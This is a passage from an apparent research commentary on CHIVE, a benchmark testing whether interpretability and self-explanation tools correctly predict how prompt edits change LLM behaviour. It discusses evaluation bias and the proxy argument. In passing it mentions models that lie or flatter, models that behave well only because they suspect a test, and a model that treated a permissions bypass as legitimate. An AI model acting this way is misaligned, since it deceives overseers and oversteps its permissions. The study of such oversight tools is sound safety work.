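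The improvement does not seem to come from special self-knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse also held. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports the opposite for detecting misbehaviour such as lying and flattery. A version of Qwen3.6-27B trained to answer questions about itself had an average AUC of 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data had 0.684 and 0.647. The tasks, models and training data all differ, so it is unclear which explains the disagreement.

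Training can also make labels out of date, because it changes the model they describe. Guo and colleagues found that training on such labels can still work if it also keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Where the correct explanations of the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model's explanations matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task.

Training on the written explanations gave mixed results. The larger model's accuracy at saying whether a planted hint had caused its answer rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller model's did not improve. A second test measured counterfactual simulatability, using other models as simulators to predict the effects of edits from the transcript and the target's explanation. The untrained models' explanations did not improve these predictions. The trained models' explanations made weak simulators, such as Gemma-3-12B,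 more accurate but strong ones, including Opus 4.8, less accurate.

The trained models often claimed confidently that specific edits would change their behaviour, and they were often wrong. Even an unreliable explanation can help a weak simulator, which predicts poorly from the transcript alone, but a strong simulator's accuracy can drop further if it follows a wrong explanation. The gains that Mayne and colleagues found came from much simpler cases, mostly records with a few listed features, where there are fewer possible causes for an explanation to identify.

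### Bias in the choice of behaviours and edits

The investigating model still chooses most of what is tested, although measuring outcomes prevents it from deciding the results. CHIVE covers behaviours that Opus, guided by a pool of 185 examples, flags as unexpected. Karvonen and colleagues revised the instructions and examples many times because early versions led Opus to flag behaviours that were uninteresting and too similar.

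Rare behaviours are also excluded. A behaviour must occur in at least 30% of responses to pass the screening, but an edit that eliminates a behaviour with a rate of 40% changes that rate by only 40 points, which is too little for the edit to count as a cause.

The agent can test only the causes it thinks of, though it sometimes finds unobvious ones. Qwen3-8B always chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the agent moved the show from first to last place in the list, the number of responses choosing it fell from 30 to 4. If the agent had tested only the show's fame, the data would contain no sign that position mattered. The false claims are also ideas the agent considered worth testing, so they are not a random sample of harmless edits.

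Edits can change more than intended. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how qualities such as sentiment affect the scores that reward models give to text. When they asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it also tended to correct typos. They therefore had it rewrite the new version to restore the original sentiment, and compared the two rewrites, since both had gone through the same corrections. This works if the unintended changes are similar in both directions and do not interact with the intended one. CHIVE instead has a model flag edits that change several things, which removes about 10% of claims. The model may miss a side effect that it does not classify as a change.

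Two other filters also rely on models: one keeps only claims with a concrete mechanism, and the other has an agent redo the edit from its description and drops claims that do not reproduce. For Gemma, the filters and the balancing of true and false claims reduced the set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. The choice of filters does not explain the main results, because the tools gave no gain on the full set either, and the trained models did slightly better than Opus there.

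Claude models flag the behaviours, write the edits and classify the responses. The tools fail similarly with GPT-5.5 and Gemini as predictors, so the failure is not specific to Claude as a predictor. These results cannot show how the tools would perform on behaviours that Claude would not have flagged.

### Tests as a proxy for questions without answers

Anyone who can run the target model can try an edit directly, so predicting the result has no practical use. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a proxy for cases that cannot be checked. Interpretability tools are most valuable in those cases, for example when a model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test and did not say so. The best available substitute is to ask questions of the same form, about why a model did something unusual, in cases where the answers can be measured. On this argument, success on the measurable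 questions would be a reason to trust a tool more in the cases that cannot be checked, and failure a reason to trust it less.

The proxy is useful only to the extent that it resembles those cases. A commentary in the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, points out that every cause in CHIVE is by construction something a tester can edit in the prompt, which favours methods that look only at inputs and outputs. A tester who wanted to find out by editing whether a model suspected a test would have to make the scenario more realistic, which is very hard if the scenario is supposed to give the model a chance to kill someone. The model's suspicion might also be easier to detect in its activations than the influence of a parameter name would be.

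Plausible causes of a behaviour seem easy to generate, and choosing between them seems harder. This weakens another defence of the tools, that they are meant to suggest causes and not to choose between them. The evidence is limited to four published cases, examined by Karvonen and colleagues, in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. When two older Claude models were given only a description of each behaviour, the same cause was among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

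I find the proxy argument most convincing for claims about causes. Anthropic's reports on new models include statements such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues note in their summary of the work that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it viewed the strategy differently, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend treating such claims as only suggestive when the evidence comes from tools that read activations. Most case studies in those reports also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so readers generally can't tell how much the tools added.
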